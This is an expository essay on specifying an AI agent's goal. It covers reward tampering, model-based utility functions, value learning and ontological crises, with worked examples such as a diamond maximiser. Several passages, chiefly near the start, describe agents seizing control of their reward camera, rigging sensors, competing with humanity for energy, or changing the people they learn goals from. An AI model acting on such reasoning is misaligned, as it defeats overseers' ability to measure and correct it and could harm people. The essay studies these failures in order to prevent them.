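In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent can go wrong even if the quantity it is supposed to maximise is measured perfectly. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box could equally display the correct amount of diamond, which would settle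 every question about units, regions and borderline cases. The agent sees the number through a camera, and its designers have it choose actions that maximise the number.

All the agent's experience fits two hypotheses. Its reward may depend on the number on the display or on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, it tries to control what the camera sees.

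Even a small chance of success can justify this test. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 a day by doing its task and would earn 1 a day if it could control its reward through the camera, but it thinks there is only a 1% chance that it can. It loses at most one day's reward, or 0.8, by running the test. If it plans 1,000 days ahead, the expected gain over the other 999 days is 0.01 × 0.2 × 999, or about 2, so it runs the test. If it plans only ten days ahead, the expected gain is 0.018, so it doesn't run the test.

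Cohen and Hutter then argue that an agent in control of its camera would be dangerous. It could never be certain that the camera would keep recording a 1, and it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. It would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives growing food as an example of what people would lack the energy to do. Limiting the reward to 1 would not stop the agent, because it would still gain slightly from each extra layer of protection.

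The argument assumes that the agent plans rationally over a long period and has no strong built-in belief that its reward comes from the display. It also assumes that the agent can interfere with its feedback and can test the hypotheses without risking much reward. The conclusion about human survival further assumes that an agent could gain so much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would defeat people in direct competition.

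The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers several designs that might avoid the problem. A *myopic* agent, like the ten-day planner above, looks only a short way ahead and may have too little to gain from the test. But it also would not build a diamond factory that took a month to yield a net gain. A risk-averse agent might avoid the test because it could go badly. Other designs have the agent imitate people or infer their goals from their behaviour.

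One of the hosts asked Cohen why the designers couldn't tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that nobody had a clear way to turn that instruction into a program for choosing actions. Language models now follow many such instructions, but developers train them partly with reward signals, so someone still has to decide what earns the reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that trained systems do not, in general, pursue reward. A later note limits this claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model that predicts what each action will lead to. The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne applies most clearly to agents that, like AIXI, predict their rewards and choose the plan with the highest total.

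Most reported cases of AI systems exploiting a badly specified objective have been harmless, and designers could usually fix the objective afterwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) acknowledge this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, but argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex environment will tend to cause a catastrophe. The harmless cases are weak evidence against this argument, because they come mostly from systems that had few ways to interfere with their reward or to stop people from correcting it.

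## Defining X inside the system's world model

Taping a photograph of diamonds over a camera changes what the camera shows but not what is in the vault. An agent whose world model includes both the vault and the tape can predict this. If its designers define N over the model's representation of the vault instead of over the camera image, the photograph doesn't increase N. Hibbard proposed goals of this kind in 2012 and called them *model-based utility functions*. Engineers had already written such goals for agents whose world models they had programmed in advance. Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so its designers must write the goal without knowing what the model will contain.

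### From a history to an amount of X

The agent begins with its *history*, h, which consists of every action it has taken and every observation it has received. It then looks for the program q that best explains h. The programs may involve chance, and the best one has the highest value of

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The starting weight ρ(q) halves with every extra bit of program length, so a longer program ends up with more weight than a shorter one only if it predicts the observations better.

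Suppose a lamp on the furnace is either on or off at each step. One program gives it an 80% chance of being on, and another gives it a 50% chance. If the lamp is on, then off, then on, the 80% program gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, while the 50% program gives it 0.5³ = 0.125. The 50% program ranks higher if it is at least one bit shorter. But if the lamp has been on for 80 steps out of 100, the 80% program gives the observed sequence about 235 million times the probability that the 50% program does, so it ranks higher unless it is at least 28 bits longer.

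AIXI averages over all the programs that fit its history, whereas Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one. This gives the utility function a single model to refer to, but the agent ignores every other program, even one that is almost as probable.

The agent then has to find X in the model. Its designers have given it a specification, which could be a text, a set of images, a table of numbers or a mathematical description, and an algorithm searches the learned model for a structure that fits. Until the model is good enough for this search, the agent follows a training goal that makes it explore. If the search finds no match, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case one appears later. In chess, designers can skip the search, because they know the whole environment and can write the goal directly in terms of the board. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't write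 a specification. Hibbard places the physical world between these cases.

Finally, the agent calculates the utility of its history:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden variables, the ones the agent can't observe. P(z | h, q) is the probability of z according to the model q, given what the agent has done and seen. The designers put the counting rule in u(h, z), which is the utility if z is what really happened. The Σ adds up the products of this probability and utility for every possible z.

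Suppose the agent has locked a vault and can no longer see inside. If its model gives a 70% chance that the vault holds 10 kg of diamond and a 30% chance that it is empty, then u(h) is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. (Hibbard keeps utilities between 0 and 1, but this example uses kilograms for simplicity.) Putting a photograph over the lens doesn't raise this number, because the agent knows it put the photograph there.

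### Guessing a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of r and v was true at the previous step, except that s randomly flips on 1% of steps.

The agent sees s and v but never r. It can switch on a simple delusion box, which replaces both of its inputs with values it chooses. At each step it guesses a value and scores 1 if the guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed" and 0 otherwise. Its actions do not affect s, r or v.

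The agent first has to discover that a hidden variable exists. When no variable is randomly flipped, its two inputs usually repeat a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to record a position in that cycle. If the agent feeds itself false inputs for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been anyway, so the position must be stored outside the inputs. Three variables are enough to explain this. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 simple candidates, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. Coincidences could still mislead the agent, so he claims only that it is very likely to learn the right model.

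Once the agent has the model, it can find r easily, because r is what s was one step earlier. An agent that saw s at the last step therefore scores 1 every time. If it switches on the box, it has to predict s instead of seeing it. Its next guess is right 99% of the time after one step of false inputs, but the flips it fails to see accumulate, so this falls to 94% after ten steps, 66% after a hundred, and 50% in the long run. The agent can predict this loss from its own model, so it leaves the box off.

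This reason disappears in a deterministic world. If chance never flips s, an agent that has learned the cycle can work out r forever without looking, so false inputs neither help nor harm it. The agent is indifferent to the box, so even a small side benefit, such as saving power by turning off a camera, could determine its choice. An agent that wrongly believed its world was deterministic would be just as indifferent, and if it stopped looking, it could not discover its mistake.

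In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent is certain of three predictions out of four and has an even chance of getting the other right, so its average score is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the box on all the time, the average would fall to 0.5. If the designers had instead defined the goal over the input rather than the variable behind it, the agent could use the box to make the input match its prediction and score 1 every time.

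Hibbard also proved that such an agent would not rewrite its own utility function. His proof assumes that the agent changes its program only when the change is a definite improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor alter the program.

He acknowledges that he shows the absence of self-delusion by example and does not prove it for any broad class of agents. He also assumes that an algorithm for matching specifications to models exists. The specification in his first example works because exactly one variable is hidden, whereas a model of a diamond factory would have a huge number of hidden variables.

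Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, added that the agent needs an accurate model of its environment. He didn't think this counted against the approach, since an agent with a bad model would fail in much simpler ways. A person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But accuracy is not enough for matching, because a model could predict every sensor reading correctly and still contain nothing that the algorithm recognises as diamond.

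### Sensors are part of the world too

Defining X in the world model prevents tampering only if X refers to the right part of the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) divides the state of the world into the distortion in the agent's sensors and everything else, called the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, the agent gains nothing by distorting its sensors.

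But the number on the vault's scale is also a fact about the state of the world. If the designers define X as that number, an empty vault with a scale rigged to show 100 kg scores higher than a vault with 10 kg of diamond and an accurate scale. The agent still cheats, even though its utility function takes the state of the world as its input, as the proposal requires. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument applies to both.

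Everitt and Hutter also considered functions that depend only slightly on the sensors. If sensor distortion can never change a state's utility by more than a small amount, it can't change a plan's value by more than that amount either. This bound helps little when the goal is "as much as possible", because even a small weight on a sensor can then have a large effect. Suppose a rule gives 99% of its weight to the kilograms of diamond in the vault and 1% to the reading on the scale. An agent that makes the scale show a million kilograms gets 10,000 points from the reading alone, as much as it would get from about ten tonnes of real diamond.

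Designers could have the agent learn the function instead of writing it themselves. In 2011 Daniel Dewey described *observation-utility agents*, which use their current utility function to score the outcomes they predict, so a plan to rewrite that function scores badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems with agents that are part of their environment, points out that someone still has to specify the goal, or at least how the agent should learn it.

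Dewey's agents can also be unsure which utility function is right, in which case they assign probabilities to several candidates, update these as evidence comes in, and average the candidates' scores, weighted by probability. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 75% to "any carbon atom with four carbon neighbours" and 25% to "only carbon atoms in a cubic crystal". Lonsdaleite, whose crystals are hexagonal, fits only the first definition, so the agent values a tonne of it about three-quarters as much as a tonne of ordinary diamond. It makes lonsdaleite only if doing so takes less than three-quarters of the resources needed to make the same amount of ordinary diamond.

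The evidence, however, comes through inputs that the agent can manipulate. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program learns its utility function from rewards and can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores a loss as +1. The program can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of +1. Only the function that scores a loss as +1 would give that reward, so the program becomes certain that this function is right and expects a utility of 1. It therefore prefers losing to the neutral position, which both functions score as 0.

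Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions for which the agent's prediction of the reward agrees with its beliefs about the utility function. The agent believes a loss brings +1 with a probability of 1/3, but a rigged sensor would bring +1 with certainty, so the rule forbids rigging it. Without rigging, a loss has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent now prefers the neutral position. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as tampering.

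In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always rigged its sensor to report the highest reward. The restricted agent chose only from permitted actions, and under most settings these left the sensor alone. These results cover a single action followed by a single reward. They also require the agent's two sets of beliefs to agree whenever its sensors are accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in general.

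The restriction also doesn't help if the pool includes the candidate "utility is whatever the sensor reports". That function fits every reading, genuine or rigged, so no reading can count against it. The designers have to leave it out or give it very little weight from the start. *Embedded Agency* describes a further danger, which is that an agent that learns its goal from people could change the people, for instance with a drug that makes them want something easier to supply.

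### Looking for diamond in an arbitrary program

All these designs need a way to find X in the agent's model. Nobody knows how to do this for AIXI, whose hypotheses are arbitrary programs. The only part of a program that the designers know how to interpret is its output, because the output is a prediction of the bits that the webcam will send.

Several very different programs could predict the same webcam images of a vault. One might list atoms and the bonds between them, with the number 6 standing for carbon. Another might contain only rules for how patches of colour move across the image. A third could even simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next.

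An algorithm that counts 6s bonded to four other 6s would find the diamond in the list of atoms. It would find nothing in the rules about patches of colour. With the simulated civilisation, it would have to search the inhabitants' thoughts for an estimate of how much diamond there is. No general rule works for all such programs. More data wouldn't solve the problem, because the programs predict the same pictures. AIXI chooses between them by length, and people may not be able to understand the shortest one.

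The version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter published in December 2025 leaves this gap open. They wanted designers to be able to choose the agent's goal, partly because an AIXI that maximises reward would arguably seek power whatever rewards people gave it. But their agent's utility function depends only on its history of actions and percepts.

Such a function can use more information than the latest camera image. For example, it could give a point for each day on which the camera shows a full vault and the agent has not moved its arm towards the lens. The agent could then pay someone else to tape up the photograph, and the designers would have to add another condition. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post from 2012, made the same objection to an earlier design, whose utility function also depended only on what the agent could see.

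Hibbard's u(h) is a function of the history, because the agent works out both q and the probabilities of z from h. A designer who discounts later scores could therefore use it in Wyeth and Hutter's agent, but would still have to supply the algorithm that finds diamond in q.

Designers of trained systems face a similar difficulty. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent itself evaluates its utility function, so the function usually has to work on the agent's internal representation of the world. If that representation is opaque, as in a neural network, the function may be very hard to write by hand.

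### Models that people can read

One proposed fix is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a language in which people know how to find the part that represents a given thing. Hibbard's examples use *dynamic Bayesian networks*, which list variables and give a rule for how each one depends on other variables now or one step earlier. These networks can represent any program with limited memory, so the agent can still consider a very wide range of worlds. Because the network is a causal model, an algorithm can start from a picture of a diamond and trace which variables caused it.

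The restriction may not keep the model readable. Suppose a direct description of the factory takes 12,000 bits in this language. If the language can describe a simple computer in 1,000 bits, and a 9,000-bit program for that computer can predict the factory, the indirect description is 2,000 bits shorter and so starts with 2^2000 times as much weight. The agent would then learn a network whose variables are the memory cells of an imaginary computer, and the diamond would be as hard to find there as in AIXI's programs.

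Hibbard also mentions that networks people write out as tables are poor at expressing repetition, so a table might need a separate entry for each of a million identical atoms. He suggests that an ordinary programming language with random numbers, but without features such as recursion, could express the same models more compactly.

A more ambitious proposal is to write the world model in a language built from objects, causal relations and categories of similar things. The language's designers would hope that the simplest accurate model of our world in this language already has a category for diamond. The model might label this category only with an arbitrary number, but an algorithm could search the categories for it. This is only a direction for research, and nothing guarantees that the simplest model would have a category for diamond.

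The algorithm could look for diamond by its atomic structure. It would search the model for things that have six parts of one kind and about six of another at their centre, and that are each bonded to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. The designers wouldn't need to know how the model represents protons. But if they left the number of protons out of the description, the search would also find silicon, whose atoms form crystals with the same arrangement.

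A description can also be too detailed for the model. A practical agent would not represent every stone atom by atom. It might record only a stone's size, weight and hardness, and think about atoms only when planning chemistry. Its utility function would have to identify the same diamond in both descriptions. *Embedded Agency* lists how to use several such levels of description as an open problem.

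Alternatively, the designers could define X as the cause of certain percepts. They would give the agent pictures of diamonds and have it find what in its model produces them. This works even if the model contains no atoms. But a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light, the lens, the camera's electronics and, for a picture taken from a magazine, ink.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, found a stranger problem with this definition. An agent advanced enough to reason about distant civilisations has to consider that one of them might simulate agents like it and give them the same inputs. Suppose it believes there are 999 such simulations for every real factory, and it can't tell whether it is in a simulation or a real factory. It is then 99.9% sure that something in a computer is causing its diamond pictures. Whoever runs the simulations can decide what that something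 is without ever contacting the agent, as long as the agent predicts the decision.

The objection applies only if the agent takes such civilisations seriously and thinks it is as likely to be any one of the copies as the original. Otherwise, the most probable cause is a stone in front of the camera. But designers who define X as the most probable cause would rely on the agent's beliefs about distant civilisations.

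Either kind of search may return several matches. The agent could treat each match as a hypothesis about X and maximise the expected amount of X. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to X being carbon crystals and 40% to silicon crystals, and the energy that makes one kilogram of carbon crystal makes two of silicon. Making carbon then yields an expected 0.6 kilograms of X, and making silicon yields 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the agent makes silicon even though it thinks its designers probably meant carbon.

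Asking its programmers whenever the matches lead to different plans would be safer, but the agent would have to find the programmers in its model. A definition by cause may work better for them than for diamond, because they are the people who caused the agent's code to exist.

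## What happens to X when the world model changes

Suppose the designers have found the variable for diamond in the agent's world model and attached the counting rule to it. The agent keeps learning and finds a different model that predicts its observations better. If the new model has no variable for diamond, the counting rule has nothing to count. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. An *ontology* is the set of objects and states that a model describes, and the crisis occurs when an agent's goal refers to the states of an old ontology and the agent comes to believe a new one. The agent can't make plans until it has worked out what its goal means in the new ontology.

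His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the designers can write the goal in terms of atoms. Atoms are not basic objects in a quantum model, which may not include them at all.

A goal defined over percepts avoids the problem, because the possible camera images stay the same whatever the agent believes causes them. De Blanc rejected this solution, since the agent may manipulate its reward signal.

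### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function, U, and adding a map, φ, from the new states to the old ones. To score a new state, the agent translates it with φ and applies U to the result, which gives the combined function U∘φ. A new state may partly fit several old ones, so φ assigns probabilities to the old states, and the new state's score is their expected utility.

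Ideally, the agent would start with many possible ontologies, and its designers would translate U into all of them before turning it on. De Blanc worked out the case of one old model and one new one, each with a fixed number of hidden states and both with the same actions and sensors. In each model, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other for each action, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

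He chose φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse of φ. With a good pair of maps, either model can be used in place of the other. For a given action, φ translates a state in the new model into the old model, the old model predicts what the action does, and φ⁻¹ translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

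*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how badly one probability distribution, q, approximates another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × log₂(p(i)/q(i))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If p is certain of an outcome and q gives it a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit. If q gives it 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits, and if q rules it out, the divergence is infinite. With T₀ and A₀ for the old model's tables and T₁ and A₁ for the new model's, the best maps minimise

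Σ D(T₁‖φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀‖φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀‖A₁φ⁻¹)

The sums are over all actions, and D for a pair of tables is the sum of the divergences for every starting state. The products apply from right to left, so φ⁻¹T₀φ means translating into the old model, acting, and then translating back.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that the agent believes has four positions. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while all other positions have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions.

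Most people would expect it to go to the right end anyway. To find φ, de Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total divergence, a method known as hill climbing. The best of ten runs produced this map:

| New position | Old position under φ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
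| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The sensors determine how φ matches the ends. If φ never matched the new right end with the old one, what the agent sees there would have probability zero under the old model, and the divergence would be infinite. The new middle position is two steps from each end. Old position 2 is two steps from the right end but only one from the left, and old position 3 is the reverse. Both fit equally well, so φ splits the middle position about evenly between them. Only the right end scores 1, so the agent's goal is still to reach it.

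The translation is less accurate than this result suggests. A step to the right from the middle of the new corridor always leads to position 4, but the translated prediction gives position 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end about 50%. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. That holds well for the ends, but the new middle position comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

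The change would cause more trouble for a goal of the form "as far right as possible". Suppose the old positions are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the new ones are worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The order is right, but a step at either end of the corridor is worth twice as much as a step in the middle. This spacing affects what the agent chooses under uncertainty. Suppose it can either stay at the second position from the left or take a gamble with a 30% chance of the right end and a 70% chance of the left end. The agent stays, because staying is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.9. If the designers had spread the same range evenly over the five positions, staying would be worth 0.75 and the agent would gamble. The old goal doesn't determine which spacing is correct.

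De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said he wanted to open the subject rather than settle it. The method covers only finite models and is impractical for large ones. A model of 100 sites, each of which may or may not hold an atom, has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, so a map between two such models would need a table with about 10^60 entries. Hill climbing can also get stuck on a map that no small change improves, even though a very different map would be better, and his program found several such maps. He left open how to handle new sensors, two models with time steps of different lengths, and models with continuous states.

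The method also can't distinguish states that behave alike. Suppose the agent can never open a vault or detect what is inside. "Full" and "empty" then lead to the same sensor readings after every action. If both models contain both states, matching full with empty gives the same total divergence as matching full with full, although the designers care whether the vault is full.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the proposal, one commenter thought it premature to look for algorithms when choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used KL divergence, which generally changes if p and q are swapped, and whether this could make an agent behave erratically as it moved between ontologies. De Blanc did specify the direction, always treating a model's own table as the truth and the translated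 one as the approximation. But he gave no reason for preferring this measure to others, and in a less symmetrical example the choice could affect the agent's resulting goal.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that, unlike de Blanc's, can't replace its model. Yudkowsky, who wrote the article, imagined a version of AIXI whose only hypotheses are universes of classical atoms, as a physicist might have pictured them in 1900. The agent represents each universe as a list of atoms and their bonds, in which carbon atoms are objects of type 6, so a rule that counts type-6 atoms bonded to four other type-6 atoms works on every universe the agent can consider. Each universe also contains the agent's computer, and a fixed rule turns the simulated light that reaches the webcam into a predicted image.

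The real universe is not made of classical atoms, and sooner or later the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. Classical atoms don't produce those results by themselves, but they can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest atomic universe that fits the agent's observations therefore contains an enormous computer that runs such a simulation and controls the webcam. The agent concludes that it is looking at a simulation, and tries to make as much diamond as possible in the universe outside it. Yudkowsky thought it unclear what the agent would actually do.

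Its reasoning is sound, given its hypotheses. By leaving universes made of quarks off the list, the designers gave them a probability of zero. They would have got the same behaviour from an agent that believed in quarks but assigned every quark universe the same utility, c. For such an agent,

E[N | π] = P(atoms) × E[N | atoms, π] + P(quarks) × c

The agent's actions can't change which physics is true, so the second term is the same for every policy. Only the first term affects how policies rank, and their order is the same for any P(atoms) above zero.

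Suppose plan A makes a tonne of diamond if the universe consists of quarks, and nothing outside the simulation if it consists of atoms. Plan B makes nothing in the quark universe, and one gram outside the simulation in the atom universe. An agent that is certain of atoms expects 0 grams from A and 1 gram from B, so it chooses B. An agent that is 99.9999% sure of quarks, with c equal to 0, scores A at 0 and B at a millionth of a gram, so it also chooses B.

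Teaching the agent better physics would therefore not be enough. If the designers added quark universes to its hypotheses but left the counting rule alone, the rule would return 0 for all of them, because they contain no objects of type 6. The agent would have the right physics but no reason to make diamond in the real world.

A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and a bond is a pair of shared electrons, then apply its old rule to those. Arbital calls this the *utility rebinding problem*, and said in 2016 or earlier that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ is arguably a candidate for small finite models, but it wouldn't help an agent that had already explained the quantum evidence by supposing that a giant computer produces it. A map that matched the two models' predictions would pair each quantum state with a state of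 that computer's memory. The old rule counts the diamond around the computer, so the translated rule need not score a quantum world full of diamond higher than one with none.

Designers today know about quantum mechanics and wouldn't make this exact mistake. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something more fundamental may underlie those fields.

### Whether such an agent has a crisis

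In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, ranked the possible results of an ontological crisis by how dangerous they are. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a master's thesis in philosophy, reproduces his list. Armstrong saw no danger if the agent could no longer understand the world at all, which he thought very unlikely. He rated the danger as low if the crisis scrambled the utility function so badly that the agent could no longer influence its value. He rated it as very high if the agent could still influence a scrambled function, although people might notice the change. He thought the worst case was a function that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the problem hard to detect.

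One reply to Armstrong was that an agent whose prior probabilities and utility function use the same ontology can never abandon that ontology. Given new evidence, the agent either becomes more and more confused or explains the evidence in its original terms. Either way, its utility function applies as before.

The classical-atom agent bears this out. It never has to choose between ontologies, and its counting rule always works, so on de Blanc's definition it has no crisis. Its designers still don't get their diamond, and the reply conceded that the utility function might no longer correspond to reality as they intended. The reply also doubted that anyone would build an agent with a hand-written prior and a utility function in the same terms. If an agent learns its model instead, the model can change while the goal stays in the old terms, which is the case de Blanc had in mind.

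The same agent is a reason to doubt Armstrong's rating of "low". It has lost interest in almost everything it can affect, but it still acts on whatever small chance remains of influencing diamond somewhere, and it might use a great deal of the real world's matter and energy to do so.

Even if designers combine the two approaches, so that the agent predicts with whatever model works best but judges outcomes only in its original terms, the agent still needs φ. To judge a predicted quantum state in terms of atoms, it has to translate the state into atoms.

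### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

Redefining carbon as "a nucleus with six protons" is more than a factual correction, because an agent that discovers neutrons also discovers several kinds of carbon. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. It forms the same bonds but is heavier and radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The agent can know all of this and still not know whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

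Arbital's definition of diamond allows carbon atoms with any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. A designer in 1900 could not have included that clause, because neutrons had not been discovered. Whether carbon-14 should count also depends on what the diamond is for, so people who agree on the nuclear physics can still disagree. Someone who wants a hard cutting tool next year might accept it, but someone who wants diamond to last a million years would not, because carbon-14 decays.

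Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning how much people should care about it. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature with only some of them. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, people would disagree on moral grounds about how to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, because the definition would determine how much a chimpanzee matters.

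De Blanc's method would give an answer in both cases, because φ has to map every new state onto the old model. Carbon-14 behaves so much like the old model's carbon that φ would probably count nearly all of it. A chimpanzee would count partly as a person, depending on how well the old model's idea of a person predicted its behaviour, which is a strange basis for deciding how much to care about an animal.

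Yudkowsky suggested that theorists may need to separate the formal part of the problem from these borderline cases. Solving the formal part would let the agent match its old concept of carbon to at least carbon-12, the ordinary kind. In borderline cases, the agent would have to recognise that the answer was unclear and ask its programmers. A change of model can interfere with asking too, because an agent that identifies its programmers as things made of carbon atoms may not find them in a new model that contains only quantum fields.

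People also have to reinterpret their goals when their picture of the world changes. Pärnpuu gives the example of a devout Christian who loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now for the common good. Arbital suggests that someone who feels that nothing matters after learning that everything consists of atoms resembles an agent that values only fundamental carbon. On this view, human desires respond to the brain's built-in way of representing people, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires.

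De Blanc thought that researchers should find out how people resolve such crises and perhaps use the same methods in machines. But people don't always know how they would want to resolve one. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a case that its author could not settle, in which the distinction between past and future depends on the reference frame, as it can in relativity. A diamond maximiser that gives less weight to later amounts of diamond would face a version of this problem, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much later an event is.

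### New descriptions of the same world

A practical agent, which describes the world at several levels of detail, would probably have trouble with its goal long before it discovered new physics. Arbital points out that such an agent can find a more efficient way to represent diamond while its model of physics stays the same.

Suppose the agent's model of the vault begins as a list of 10,000 stones of one gram each, and the counting rule adds up the weights on the list to get 10 kg. The agent then finds that it can predict what happens in the vault just as well by storing only the average density of the material on each shelf, so it drops the list to save memory. The counting rule now adds up an empty list and returns 0 for every plan. As a result, the agent no longer prefers plans that keep the vault full, even though it has learned nothing new about diamond.

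The designers could forbid changes to this part of the model, but then the agent couldn't improve its predictions about the thing it is supposed to maximise. They could instead have it repeat the search for diamond after every change, which requires a search that works at every level of description. When Yudkowsky wrote the article, nobody had proposed a formal theory of how to reason with probabilities across several levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

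A goal can also become unclear when the world model grows. Pärnpuu changed de Blanc's corridor into a square of four rows. The agent is in the second row and can still move only left and right. If the first row has five positions and the others have four, the agent can't reach the position furthest to the right. It is then unclear whether "the right end" means the end of the agent's own row or the end of the longest one.

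Another of his examples is an agent that does everyday jobs, such as driving people to work, because they add to economic growth. Pärnpuu worried that after the agent learned astronomy, one car journey would count for so little on a cosmic scale that the agent might turn to something undesirable. The change of scale alone would not cause this, because if the agent divides the value of every plan by the same enormous number, driving still ranks above staying at home. The danger comes from the new plans that a larger world makes possible, such as abandoning the city to build factories in space.

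Pärnpuu proposed that the agent simulate the results of using the old model and the new one, and keep whichever lets it achieve its original goal better. He saw that this requires a measure of success that the change of model doesn't affect, and that a damaged measure might keep producing plausible but wrong numbers. The proposal has a further problem for an agent that maximises X. If X is diamond, a model that classes graphite as diamond will give a higher count than one that doesn't, so an agent that picks its model by that count will prefer the mistaken one.

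### How far two theories can be matched

Pärnpuu mainly argues that ontology identification covers several problems of very different difficulty. He thought a change was easiest to handle when a *bridge law* connects the old terms to the new. Physicists can explain heat by the motion of molecules, so an agent with de Blanc's temperature goal could rewrite that goal in terms of molecules. Chemical bonds are another standard example, which puts diamond among the easier cases.

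Bridge laws become harder to use when many different things at the lower level can produce the same thing at the higher level, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Two people who burn their hands are both in pain, even though their brain activity differs. Different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. An agent that learned to recognise pain or blue eyes from only one pattern would miss the others, perhaps without realising it. It might correct this by observing more cases, or it might need to understand why the different patterns have the same result. Carbon is a mild example, because a short rule covers nuclei with six, seven or eight neutrons, all of which behave as carbon.

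Pärnpuu took the hardest cases from Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science. In 1962 Feyerabend argued that when one general theory replaces another, the old concepts often have no logical connection to the new ones, even if the words stay the same. Newton's theory and Einstein's both describe the motion of the planets well, but "mass" means something different in each. Suppose designers who know only Newton's theory tell an agent to maximise the mass of diamond in a vault. In Newton's theory, heating a diamond leaves its mass unchanged. In Einstein's, the extra energy adds mass, although heating a kilogram by 1,000 degrees adds less than a ten-millionth of a gram. The instruction doesn't specify whether that increase counts. Pärnpuu concluded that neither logic nor further observation would settle such cases, and that the agent would need some understanding of the theories themselves.

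De Blanc's method compares only what the two theories predict, so they don't need to share any concepts. Feyerabend accepted that rival theories can fit the same observations. But de Blanc expected to find a good map between the theories because two models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore each other, and Feyerabend's argument gives a reason to doubt this. The classical-atom agent is an extreme case. The universe it models, which contains the giant computer, produces the same webcam images as the real quantum universe, but a real diamond corresponds to a pattern in the computer's memory.

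That example is artificial, because the agent adopted its strange model only after its designers had ruled out the better one. Systems that are free to learn any model may end up with more similar models. Theorists have since tried to work out when this must happen. One approach uses *natural latents*, which are variables that different accurate models of the same data should share under certain conditions.

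## Translating a human concept of X into the system's variables

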